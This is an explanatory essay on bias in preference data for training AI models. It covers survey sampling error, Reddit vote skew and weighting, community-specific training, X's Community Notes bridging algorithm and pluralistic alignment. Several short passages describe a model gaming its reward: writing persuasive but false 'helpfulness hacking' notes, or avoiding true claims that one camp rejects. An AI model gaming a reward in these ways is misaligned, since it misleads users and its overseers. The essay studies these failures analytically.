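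A random sample of 400 people typically misses by about that much, so Meng gives the 2.3 million answers an *effective sample size* of 400. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers, which assumes random sampling, would be 0.06 points. Enlarging such a dataset shrinks the stated margin of error but not the actual error.

Size does help once a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares a self-reported file covering 80% of a population with a survey of 1% of that population that has a 60% response rate. The file is more accurate unless its ρ is more than 26 times the survey's. If the file covers half the population, the threshold drops to 13 times. Reddit reaches only a quarter of American adults and a much smaller share of the world.

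Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because it depends on how the people in the data differ from the people missing from it. Meng could calculate it for Trump's support because the election later provided his actual vote share.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and three colleagues compared three big surveys' estimates of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021). The table shows how far each survey overestimated the share of American adults with at least one dose in mid-May 2021.

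| Survey | Answers | Overestimate | Main traits used in weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points | age, sex, state |
| US Census Bureau's Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | age, sex, state, education, race |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4 points | age, sex, education, race, income, region, sometimes party |

Even if the official count was off by as much as 5%, the Facebook survey's error was between 14 and 20 percentage points. In April, its effective sample size was below 10.

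Education explains some of the error, but not most of it. After weighting, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of the Facebook sample in late March, compared with 39% of adults, and they were less likely than graduates to be vaccinated. If vaccination rates at each level of education matched those in the Census survey, the sample's education mix would raise the estimate by only about 3 points, and the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time. The Census Bureau did weight on education and race, but its survey was still 14 points off in May.

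The small survey did better mainly because Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen postal addresses and lends tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave using only age and sex, roughly as Facebook's partners had done, the estimate was still only 2 points too high. Small size did not guarantee accuracy, though, since two of three other modest-sized online surveys they examined also missed the official figure.

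Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, accept in their reply, *Big data, big problems*, that it overestimated vaccination, but they object to judging it by a single number. They had designed it to detect changes and compare places. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Errors that are similar everywhere leave a ranking mostly intact. Bradley and colleagues also found that the survey's ranking of states had become fairly good by May, although the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

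This exchange matters for preference data because a preference pair records which of two responses ranked higher. A developer who only needs to know which response more people prefer can tolerate an error in the percentage, as long as the error doesn't move it across 50%.

### When the error changes a label

Suppose again that the public is split evenly between the parties. Pew Research Center found that 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans use Reddit, so Democrats would be 62% of its users. Suppose also that these users think like others in their party and that all of them vote. The table gives the percentage who prefer response A on two invented questions.

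| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Public | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 70 | 28 | 49 | 54 |
| Lopsided | 92 | 50 | 71 | 76 |

On the close question, the public prefers B but Reddit users prefer A, so a preference pair built from Reddit votes marks the wrong response as preferred. Meng's formula gives the error as ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ. Here ρ, the correlation between using Reddit and preferring A, is 0.057. The share of adults who use Reddit, f, is 0.26, which makes the middle term 1.69, and σ, the standard deviation of the preference, is 0.5. The resulting error is 4.8 points. A random sample of about 106 people would typically be off by as much, even though more than 60 million American adults use Reddit.

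More votes from the same users would not reduce this error. If only a random 1% of Reddit users voted, ρ would fall to 0.005, but the middle term would rise to almost 20, and the error would still be 4.8 points.

The parties are also 42 points apart on the lopsided question, so the error is the same size, but A wins among both the public and Reddit users. The error therefore changes only the strength of the preference, not the label. A reward model fitted to the public's choices would score A 0.90 above B, and one fitted to Reddit users' choices would score it 1.14 above.

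Under these assumptions, the surplus of Democrats can reverse a label only if at least 41% of the public supports the response that the majority rejects. If more than 62% of Reddit's voters favour a response, most of the public does too, however far apart the parties are. The Stanford researchers advise keeping only pairs in which one response scores at least twice as high as the other. That would correspond to 67% support if scores worked like a straight choice between two replies, which is not quite the case. The rule should therefore remove most such reversals. It would also remove most questions on which people are closely divided, so a reward model trained on the remaining pairs would get no direct evidence about those questions. Differences in age, education and country can add to the party skew, so the safe threshold is probably higher than 62%.

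One reversed label on a question that splits 49 to 51 does little harm, because almost as many people wanted A as B. But whenever party skew reverses a label in the Reddit votes, the reversal favours the Democrats' choice, and a reward model can learn a pattern that consistent. A random sample of 106 people would also choose A here about four times in ten, but its mistakes would favour Democrats on some questions and Republicans on others, so a reward model trained on thousands of pairs would largely average them out.

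### Weighting, and how it worked on Xbox

Researchers could easily correct the result on the close question if they knew each voter's party. Democrats are 61.5% of the voters and 50% of the public, so each Democrat's vote should count as 50/61.5, or 0.81 votes, and each Republican's as 50/38.5, or 1.30 votes. The weighted result is 49% for A, the same as the public's figure.

The best-known demonstration on a very lopsided sample is the Xbox study by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues. During the last 45 days of the 2012 presidential campaign, they collected 750,148 interviews with 345,858 players through Microsoft's Xbox games console. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the votes cast for the two main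 candidates.

Before a player's first poll, the researchers asked for the player's sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and vote in 2008. They then worked in two steps:

1. They divided the electorate into every possible combination of these traits, 176,256 groups in all. With an average of two players per group, a simple average within each one would have been useless. They fitted a statistical model that estimates how each trait affects support for Obama, so that a group with few or no players borrows information from similar groups.
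2. They averaged the groups' estimates, counting each group according to its share of the electorate, which they took from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's support was 0.6 points from the result. Half the estimates for the states and Washington, DC, were within 1.8 points of the results. For women aged 65 and over, presumably one of the rarest groups on Xbox, the model estimated Obama's support at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

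Weighting can therefore correct a sample far more skewed than Reddit's. It worked here because three conditions held. The researchers knew every player's traits. The sample was also large enough that the 7% who were women still numbered about 24,000 of 345,858 players. And players' answers were similar enough to those of non-players with the same traits to stand in for them.

The last condition is the hardest to check. It was probably easier to meet on Xbox than it would be for preference data, because party and previous vote predict the next vote very well. Once a pollster knows that somebody is a Democrat who voted for Obama in 2008, knowing that they own a games console adds little to the prediction. No known trait predicts as strongly whether a person will prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*,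 note that researchers can't tell in advance which traits they will need to control for. Age and sex are the usual candidates, but Shah and colleagues suggest that even handedness might one day matter.

Suppose the condition fails on the close question, and 36% of Reddit's Republicans prefer A, compared with 26% of other Republicans. Among all Republicans the figure is still 28%, because only a fifth of them use Reddit. The unweighted votes now put A at 57%. Perfect weighting by party lowers this to 53%, which halves the error and raises the effective sample size from about 40 to about 156, but still gives the wrong label.

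Evidence from the platforms suggests this kind of failure is common. Weighting by age alone would have left most of Twitter's Democratic lean in place in 2019, and would have moved the sample of British X users further from the public.

The choice of traits can also affect the trends a sample appears to show. Using the same Xbox panel, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party as well as demographic traits, and found that little of the movement in the polls came from people changing their minds. Much of it came from changes in how often Democrats and Republicans responded during the campaign. Forum votes are open to the same effect, since news that pleases one party could bring more of its members to the site and shift the votes without changing anyone's opinion.

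Weights also contain errors. If one in 1,000 members of a group uses a forum, but researchers believe it is one in 2,000, they will count every vote from that group twice as heavily as they should. Meng argues that for populations of millions, weights based on estimates like these can't bring ρ down to the level that random sampling achieves. Andrew Gelman, one of the four researchers behind the Xbox study, called survey weighting "a mess" in a 2007 article.

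### Votes without voters

Forum votes don't meet the first condition for weighting, because a score doesn't show who voted. If a comment has a score of 54, no calculation can recover from it how many of the votes came from Republicans, pensioners or Nigerians, so there are no group totals to multiply by weights such as 0.81 or 1.30.

Knowing the demographic make-up of Reddit's users as a whole doesn't help much. Researchers could use it to correct the skew if every forum had the same mix of voters and they knew how each group voted on each pair. But the mix varies between forums, as the many women among the known members of r/AmItheAsshole show, and researchers don't know how each group voted. They could give some subreddits more weight than others, but that wouldn't correct the mix of people within each one.

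Reddit itself is better placed, because it has to know which account cast each vote to prevent double voting. It could ask a sample of its users about their age, education and politics, as the Xbox researchers did, and weight the votes of those who replied. The people who reply might differ from those who don't, and the result would still cover only Reddit's users. There would be enough votes to weight from American adults over 65, 6% of whom use the site, but none from people without internet access.

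### Guessing who the users are

Researchers who can't ask users about themselves sometimes estimate traits such as age and sex instead. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, trained a model to do this for Twitter users in 32 languages, and to recognise accounts that belong to organisations. The model uses each account's username, screen name, short biography and profile picture. The researchers then compared the estimated numbers of users in European regions with census figures to work out how likely each kind of person was to be on Twitter, and used those likelihoods to get more accurate population counts.

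Guessing users' traits this way can show roughly who is missing, which an anonymous score does not, but it has limits even on Twitter. The oldest of the model's four age bands starts at 40, so it can't separate people of 45 from people of 75. Paid workers who judged a sample of profiles agreed well on sex (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but only moderately on age (0.57). The researchers left out education and income because few censuses publish the figures needed to train and test the model. Education was also among the traits missing from the Facebook survey's weights.

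Most Reddit accounts use a pseudonym and show no photograph, so researchers would have to estimate users' traits from what they write. Methods for estimating age and sex from posts exist, but they need a lot of text from each person. They also estimate the traits of the person who wrote a comment, whereas its score comes from readers, many of whom write nothing on that page. The approach suits r/AmItheAsshole better because each judgment there is a comment by a particular account, so researchers could weight the judgments by the commenters' estimated traits.

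Weighting by guessed party corrects less of the skew than the accuracy of the guesses suggests. In the close question above, if a program guessed each voter's party correctly 80% of the time, more than a quarter of the voters it labeled Republican would be Democrats, and 40% of that group would prefer A instead of 28%. Weighting by the guessed parties would give 52% for A, against 54% unweighted and 49% among the public. With 90% accuracy the result would be just under 51%, still a majority for A. The program would have to be right about 95% of the time for the weighted majority to match the public's. A researcher who knew exactly how often the program was wrong could correct for its errors, but measuring that requires a group of Reddit voters whose party is already known.

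Guessing users' groups from text is also a problem when the text expresses the opinions under study. A program that learns to recognise Republicans by what they say about immigration will label a Democrat who wants less immigration as a Republican. The two guessed groups will then disagree more about immigration than the real parties do. Wang, Hale and colleagues avoided using tweets for their guesses partly because many studies go on to analyse the same language.

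### Measuring the skew directly

Bradley and colleagues describe a more reliable correction. Since June 2021, the polling partnership AP–NORC has weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that the share of vaccinated people matches the official count, which by design removes the error on that question. There is no official count of which of two responses people prefer, but researchers could create a benchmark for a few hundred pairs by asking a random sample of adults to judge them. With 1,000 judgments per pair, the typical random error would be 1.6 percentage points, a third of the Reddit error in the example.

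The comparison would give ρ for those pairs. Bradley and colleagues suggest that researchers can use ρ measured on one outcome to correct others, under stated assumptions about how the outcomes are related. For forum votes, this would mean assuming that, say, two questions about family duties are similarly skewed. A correction measured on baking questions would not help with questions about immigration.

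Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests when combining them with large ones. On the close question, expected error would be smallest with about nine tenths of the weight on the 1,000 randomly chosen adults and one tenth on the votes of all Reddit's American users.

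## Training on separate communities, or on agreement between opposed groups

Weighting changes how much each group counts but still produces one preference for everybody, so people in the minority get the answer they like less. Some researchers instead train a model to answer each online community the way its members like. Others use *bridging*, which rewards an answer only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well.

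### Telling the model who is asking

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, put the subreddit's name before each question during training, so their model could learn that r/Conservative prefers one reply and r/askliberal the other. An ordinary model would learn only which reply had more support overall.

They collected 1.37 million preference pairs from 187 subreddits on politics, gender and sexuality, finance, history and science. They used the Stanford dataset's time rule and required a twofold gap in votes. But they looked for forums that discuss the same subjects and whose members want different things, rather than for questions with some objective basis. For example, r/History doesn't share r/AskHistorians' demand for sources.

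They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 by direct preference optimisation, once with the subreddit names and once without. GPT-4 then predicted which model's reply to each new question would get more upvotes in that subreddit. In another test, they gave the model the name of a random subreddit from the same subject group. The figures are percentages of comparisons won, so 50 means no difference.

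| Subject | Right name, against a model trained without names | Random name, against the right name |
|---|---|---|
| History | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Politics | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| Finance | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Science | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0 | 46.1 |

The correct subreddit name helped and a wrong one hurt in every subject, but both effects were small. One reason is that many questions are easy to trace to their subreddit. The name helped less when a separate program could guess the subreddit from the question alone.

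Kumar and colleagues also wanted members of the subreddits to judge the replies, but couldn't recruit enough of them. They instead recruited people who resembled the members and asked them which reply would get more upvotes. Of these judges, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally. Across eight subreddits, they chose the model given the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the other model 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 51% against 28%, although that result rests on 29 questions. The researchers suggest that the name helps most with groups that language models otherwise represent badly. The judges agreed with each other only moderately (0.36 out of 1, corrected for chance), which might be expected because they were guessing at other people's preferences.

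Both comments in a pair come from the same thread, so the subreddit's name can't be used to tell which one won. This rules out the harmful shortcut that Scott and Roberts' reward model got from knowing the forum and time of posting. The name helps only by linking kinds of reply to kinds of community.

Training on separate communities still averages preferences within each one. Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, so Kumar and colleagues had to assume that everyone in a subreddit wants the same thing. A reply that 60% of r/Conservative's voters like is therefore treated as the preference of the whole subreddit. Members who keep quiet because they feel outnumbered have no more influence than before. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a model fitted to each community could reinforce its stereotypes and leave out members who disagree with the majority. The method would also be hard to apply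 to a public chatbot, because most of its users don't arrive from a subreddit, and many people belong to several subreddits with different preferences.

### Learning from what a community accepts

Many communities have too few votes for this, or don't vote at all. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, build preference pairs without anyone having compared two replies. They assume that a community's taste shows in the replies it tolerates and responds to. The method has five steps:

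1. Collect posts along with the replies that the community accepted, meaning that moderators left them up and members upvoted, shared or answered them.
2. Turn every post and reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the distance between two lists measures how much the texts differ.
3. For a new post, find the 150 collected posts closest to it, and take the replies that those posts received.
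4. Score a candidate reply by how closely the accepted replies surround it. An accepted reply at distance d adds exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. The score is the average of these contributions.
5. Score two candidate replies, mark the one with the higher score as preferred, and train the model on the resulting pairs by direct preference optimisation.

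Suppose there are three accepted replies and σ is 1. Candidate P lies at distances 1, 1 and 2 from them, and candidate Q at distances 2, 2 and 3. P's contributions are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.45. Q's are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.01, which average 0.09. P is therefore the preferred candidate in the pair.

Gerard and Volkova tested the scores against real votes in the Stanford pairs. The higher-scoring reply had more votes in 57% to 72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit, with r/AskCulinary lowest and r/AskHistorians highest. A reward model trained on the votes got between 65% and 80%. The method without votes came close to the reward model on r/AskHistorians (72% against 74%) but was 16 points behind on r/AskSocialScience. Comparing each candidate with 1,000 random replies, instead of replies to similar posts, usually gave worse results. The paper's description of the test names five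 subreddits, but its results cover seven, including three of those five.

The replies collected for this test included losing ones as well as winners, so the score measured how typical a reply was of its forum. Typical replies often win, especially where moderators remove most atypical ones, but the best answer to a question may be unusual. For example, a suggestion to use an enzyme to get the seeds out of raspberries is probably unlike most cooking advice. This may partly explain why the method did worst on r/AskCulinary.

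Across the forums, its accuracy was higher where the votes were more lopsided, with a correlation of 0.48. Gerard and Volkova take this as evidence that the method isn't just favouring certain replies regardless of context, but that doesn't follow. If the scores and the voters both favoured long replies, for example, accuracy would also be highest where the votes were most lopsided.

They then turned to communities with no preference pairs: eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VKontakte that document a conflict. Asking people with an eating disorder to compare replies could distress them, and outsiders could easily misjudge what is appropriate. The researchers worked with clinicians to select the data and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

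Three commercial AI models judged the replies on relevance and on how authentic they sounded, after the team had checked AI judgments against those of human experts on 200 examples. The trained model beat a general-purpose one in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but it beat a model trained only to imitate the community's posts in just 54% to 58%. (For the Reddit groups, the paper's text gives 58.8% and its table 53.8%.) Most of the improvement seems to come from imitation, with the preference pairs adding a little.

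Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", and that it reflects the values of the people most able or willing to take part. A chatbot trained this way would also affect silent readers and former members, who contribute nothing to its training. Anyone who can organise upvotes could shift what the model learns.

Suppose the members of an eating disorder forum congratulate each other on skipping meals. A reply that suggests seeing a doctor would be rare, and members might ignore it or moderators remove it, so it would lie far from the accepted replies and get a low score. A model trained on those scores would learn to congratulate people on skipping meals, and a closer fit to the forum would make it more dangerous to someone who is ill. The judges' test wouldn't catch the problem, because the congratulations would sound authentic. Gerard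 and Volkova say that any correction has to come from outside, by filtering the data or adding safety measures afterwards. They advise against using the method across a whole platform, or in communities that are small, polarised or harmful.

### How Community Notes scores agreement

A community-specific model doesn't help when everyone has to see the same text. X has this problem with Community Notes, its fact-checking programme. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first it recommended a note if at least 84% of ratings were favourable, so a large group could push through notes that only its own members liked. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the replacement.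 Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar condition for Facebook and Instagram, where people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful.

A rating counts as 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not. The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

rating = average + leniency + quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The *average* is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
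- *Leniency* is how much more readily this particular rater does so.
- *Quality* is how helpful people find this note beyond what the other terms predict.
- The *viewpoints* are positive or negative numbers. If the rater's and the note's have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.

The algorithm uses only a record of who rated which note and how, with no information about the raters' politics. It estimates the numbers that reproduce those ratings most closely, so people who have rated alike end up with similar estimated viewpoints. In the 2022 version, Twitter displayed a note if its quality score was at least 0.40, labelled it unhelpful if the score was −0.08 or lower, and otherwise labelled it "needs more ratings".

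Suppose 85 Blues, with a viewpoint of +1, and 15 Greens, with a viewpoint of −1, rate two notes. The average rating is 0.3, and nobody is especially lenient.

| Note | Blues who find it helpful | Greens who find it helpful | All raters | Quality | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 85% | 0.20 | +0.50 |
| Plain | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |

For the partisan note, the Blues' ratings give 0.3 + quality + viewpoint = 1, and the Greens' give 0.3 + quality − viewpoint = 0. Adding the two equations gives a quality of 0.20, which is too low for the note to be displayed. The plain note passes although fewer people liked it. Under the old 84% rule, the partisan note would have passed and the plain note would have failed. Another thousand Blues who liked the partisan note would barely change its quality, which depends on how each camp rates the note and hardly at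 all on the size of each camp.

If only Blues have rated a note, and all of them liked it, its quality and viewpoint must add up to 0.7, but the ratings don't determine how to divide that total. The algorithm penalizes large values by 0.15 times the square of the quality plus 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint, and picks the division with the smallest penalty. This gives a viewpoint of 0.58 and a quality of 0.12, so the note stays hidden until some Greens approve of it.

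If 90% of the public were Blues, weighting votes to match the public would put the partisan note at 90% and the plain one at 80%. Bridging favours the plain note however large the Blue majority is. It also needs only a record of how each account rated each note, not information about who the raters are. Only Reddit has such a record of its votes, so only Reddit could apply bridging to them.

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter surveyed users in December 2021 to compare ways of choosing notes. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, while those who saw a note chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. The researchers also used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so it probably overstates the effect of the one they chose. A second survey in April 2022 found a reduction of 26%, though it included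 notes that fell short of the standard for public display. Republicans found bridging's notes more helpful than the alternatives by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for Democrats. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called the notes in the second survey helpful.

### Rewarding a model for agreement

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed training language models on these ratings, a method they called *Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback*. Three of the team work on Community Notes at X. Their reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would rate a note, then use those predictions to calculate the quality that the Community Notes algorithm would assign to it. That quality would be the reward, so a note that appealed to only one camp would earn little.

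Li and colleagues did not test the proposal in an experiment, and they list several ways it could go wrong. A model that learns to please raters may write notes that are persuasive, neutral in tone and false, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It could also write every note in the same bland, inoffensive style. They suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high predicted scores, and leaving the final decision on every note to human raters.

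After X opened Community Notes to AI writers, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one from November 2025 to January 2026. Their program used xAI's Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write the notes. They adjusted the instructions by hand and did not train either model on ratings, so the experiment tests whether an AI can write notes that opposed raters accept, not whether training on the ratings would help. The program produced 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on posts from the same sample, using 108,169 ratings.

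The table gives typical ratings calculated from the study's statistical model, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). Raters are sorted by the viewpoint score that the Community Notes algorithm assigns, which in practice follows the left-right divide.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.01 |

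Li and Bakker describe the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum, which is true on average, but right-leaning raters hardly preferred them. In a version of the model that treats leaning as a continuous scale, the AI notes' advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right and 1.0 on the left, and raters further from the center prefer the human notes. Differences in sources may be part of the reason. Reuters appeared in 7.7% of AI notes and 1.6% of human ones, the BBC in 4.2% and 1.1%, and human writers more often cited posts on X.

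A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public, 13% compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing explains part of the gap, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings. Based only on ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher average quality scores (0.21 against 0.18). Most people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating. Among the rest, 54% preferred the AI note.

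Raters called the AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes, but more often said that no note was needed. They made that complaint in 37% of the unfavourable or lukewarm ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. The complaint about AI notes often arose because the program had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

Since February 2026, X has also had Grok draft notes and revise them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. This is closer to learning from community feedback, but the feedback changes the note, not the model's parameters. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The last version usually scored better than the first, and suggestions from people with strong political leanings were followed by smaller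 improvements. Only 1.8% of these notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of notes by people. Half of them had five raters or fewer, while the median for notes by people was 23. More than three quarters of the posts had no other note, so these differences may be partly because the posts were harder to write notes for or less noticed.

### Who the raters are

Bridging corrects for one kind of imbalance among raters, but the raters are still volunteers. The people who rated Grok's collaborative notes were more politically polarised than those who rated other notes, and had cast an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a very small number of very active raters affects which notes appear, and that the most active raters are the most prone to political bias. *Quality-Sensitive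 Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the algorithm gives every rater equal influence after adjusting for ideology, so someone who checks the sources counts no more than someone who glances at the note.

Raters can also organise to change a note's rating. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and gained "helpful" status within about three hours. The channel behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The Tow Center, the research group behind the article, found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and one other.

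In the original algorithm, Wojcik and colleagues dropped raters after a first round of scoring if their early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, or if their own notes had done badly. This removed about half of all ratings. The filter excludes careless and bad-faith raters, but also anyone who sincerely and repeatedly disagrees with the outcome, so some of the final consensus comes from excluding dissenters.

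### One dimension of disagreement

The 2022 algorithm gives each person a single viewpoint number. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one and expected to add more as the number of contributors grew. The largest disagreement among X's raters may well be between left and right, but people also disagree by age, religion and country, and a single number can't capture a disagreement that doesn't follow the same divide as the largest one.

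Suppose 90% of raters under 50 and 30% of older raters find a note helpful, and the age mix is the same among Blues and Greens. If 80% of the raters are under 50, 78% of ratings in each camp are favourable. With the average still at 0.3, the note's quality is 0.48, and X displays it. If only half the raters were under 50, approval would be 60%, the quality would be 0.30, and the note would stay hidden. Because Blues and Greens agree about the note, the algorithm counts it as broadly supported, and the surplus of young people distorts the result just as it would in an ordinary vote count.

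A chatbot trained on such ratings might likewise learn to satisfy Democrats and Republicans in the United States while ignoring a disagreement between Americans and Nigerians, particularly if few Nigerians rate notes.

### Notes that are true and never win

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters reached a verdict on only 11.5% of notes. Some of the rest never get the five ratings that the algorithm requires, and others never win approval from people with enough different viewpoints. X also withdraws some notes after displaying them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that these notes were more polarised than those that stayed up, and that ratings from people of differing views had lowered their scores.

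A note may also be rated lower when the claim it addresses is hard to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that raters were slightly more likely to fault such notes for missing key points, but no more likely to call them incorrect or biased. If this holds up, notes on simple errors have an advantage over equally accurate notes on complicated ones.

On some subjects one camp rejects the facts. Suppose a note correctly says that an election official did nothing wrong, and 95% of Blues but only 20% of Greens find it helpful. Its quality is 0.575 − 0.3, or about 0.28, so it stays hidden. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI note writer for the American midterms of November 2026. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she writes that an accurate and neutrally worded correction "is no guarantee that raters will publish it". NewsGuard, a company that rates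 the credibility of news sites, found in October that 93.1% of the false midterm claims it had identified on X carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. That figure doesn't separate claims whose notes failed to win agreement from claims that nobody had written a note about.

This caution suits a rule for displaying notes. Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing good notes to displaying bad ones, and a hidden note leaves readers no worse informed than before. The same rule would have a different effect as a training reward. A model rewarded for predicted quality would receive 0.28 for the true note about the election official, and more for a vaguer one that both camps could accept. With enough training, it would learn to write the vaguer note, or to prefer subjects on which nobody objects to the facts.

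X already applies a mild form of this pressure. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties the number of notes an AI writer may submit to how often its notes succeed. Writers that please raters on both sides can submit more, even if nobody trains a model on the ratings. Eight AI bots now write half of X's notes, according to Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, so this rule influences much of what raters see, and therefore what any later model could learn from their ratings.

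## Whether a model should mirror the population's preferences

A model rewarded for broad agreement may learn to avoid true statements that one camp rejects. Whether that is a fault depends on the model's purpose, which researchers disagree about. Some want a model's answers to match public opinion. Others put more weight on how people choose the model's rules, the standards of the job it does, or subject expertise. The same forum votes can be useful for one of these aims and useless for another.

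### Matching the spread of opinion

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model adopts whatever perspective the user asks for. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 55% of a country's adults prefer A, it gives A 55% of the time.

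Distributional pluralism is literal mirroring, and Santurkar and colleagues tested for it when they compared models with Pew's respondents. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, for example to try out survey questions before paying for a survey. They see problems with using it more widely, because a general chatbot has no obvious target population and, for many open-ended questions, nobody knows how often people would give each answer.

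A model can match a population's overall preferences and still be badly wrong about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two groups of equal size answer a question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly. Of the 70 works the paper reviews on this and related subjects, only 29 both name a form of pluralism and tie it to evidence about a particular population.

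Forum votes pose two problems for training a model to mirror the public. The voters are not representative, which a platform could partly correct if it knew who they were. The usual training also rewards the top-scoring answer every time, which discards the division of opinion, and more representative voters wouldn't fix this. Sorensen and colleagues report evidence that standard feedback training makes models worse at matching the distribution of opinion in a population, and suggest training on survey answers instead.

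Suppose that 30% of a country's adults believe, wrongly, that a common vaccine causes infertility. A distributionally pluralistic model would repeat this to three in ten people who asked, which would be correct in a simulated survey but dangerous in a health assistant. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting such a model to reasonable answers, but under their definition an answer can count as reasonable because "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it, and 30% is surely a significant swath. They could reply that the vaccine question has a verified answer, so it isn't one of the questions with several reasonable answers. But then someone has to check the medical evidence, and the model's answer can no longer be decided by the poll alone.

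### A procedure that people could accept

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that no record of choices could settle what a model ought to do. People sometimes choose things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have always had little may have learned to want little. Critics of Delphi, a model trained on moral judgments, made a similar objection to averaging opinions.

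Gabriel doesn't think designers should pick the correct moral theory instead, because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality and the designers would be imposing their view on everyone else. He looks for principles that people with different values could regard as fair, and considers three ways of finding them:

- Designers could use principles that different traditions already endorse for their own reasons, such as human rights.
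- They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own beliefs or place in society.
- The public could vote on principles after open debate.

Voting, the veil of ignorance and human rights can give different answers. Suppose 60% of a country's adults want chatbots to tell gay couples that they should separate. A simple vote would adopt the rule, but people behind the veil would presumably reject it, since any of them might turn out to be gay. Human rights probably count against it too, although Gabriel notes that the most widely accepted rights are duties not to harm people, which offer limited guidance on what an AI system should do. The minority is therefore safer under the veil or human rights than under a vote, but someone has to work out what people behind the veil would choose or what the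 rights imply. Gabriel accepts some distance from current opinion, because past societies found serious injustices acceptable and ours may be making similar mistakes.

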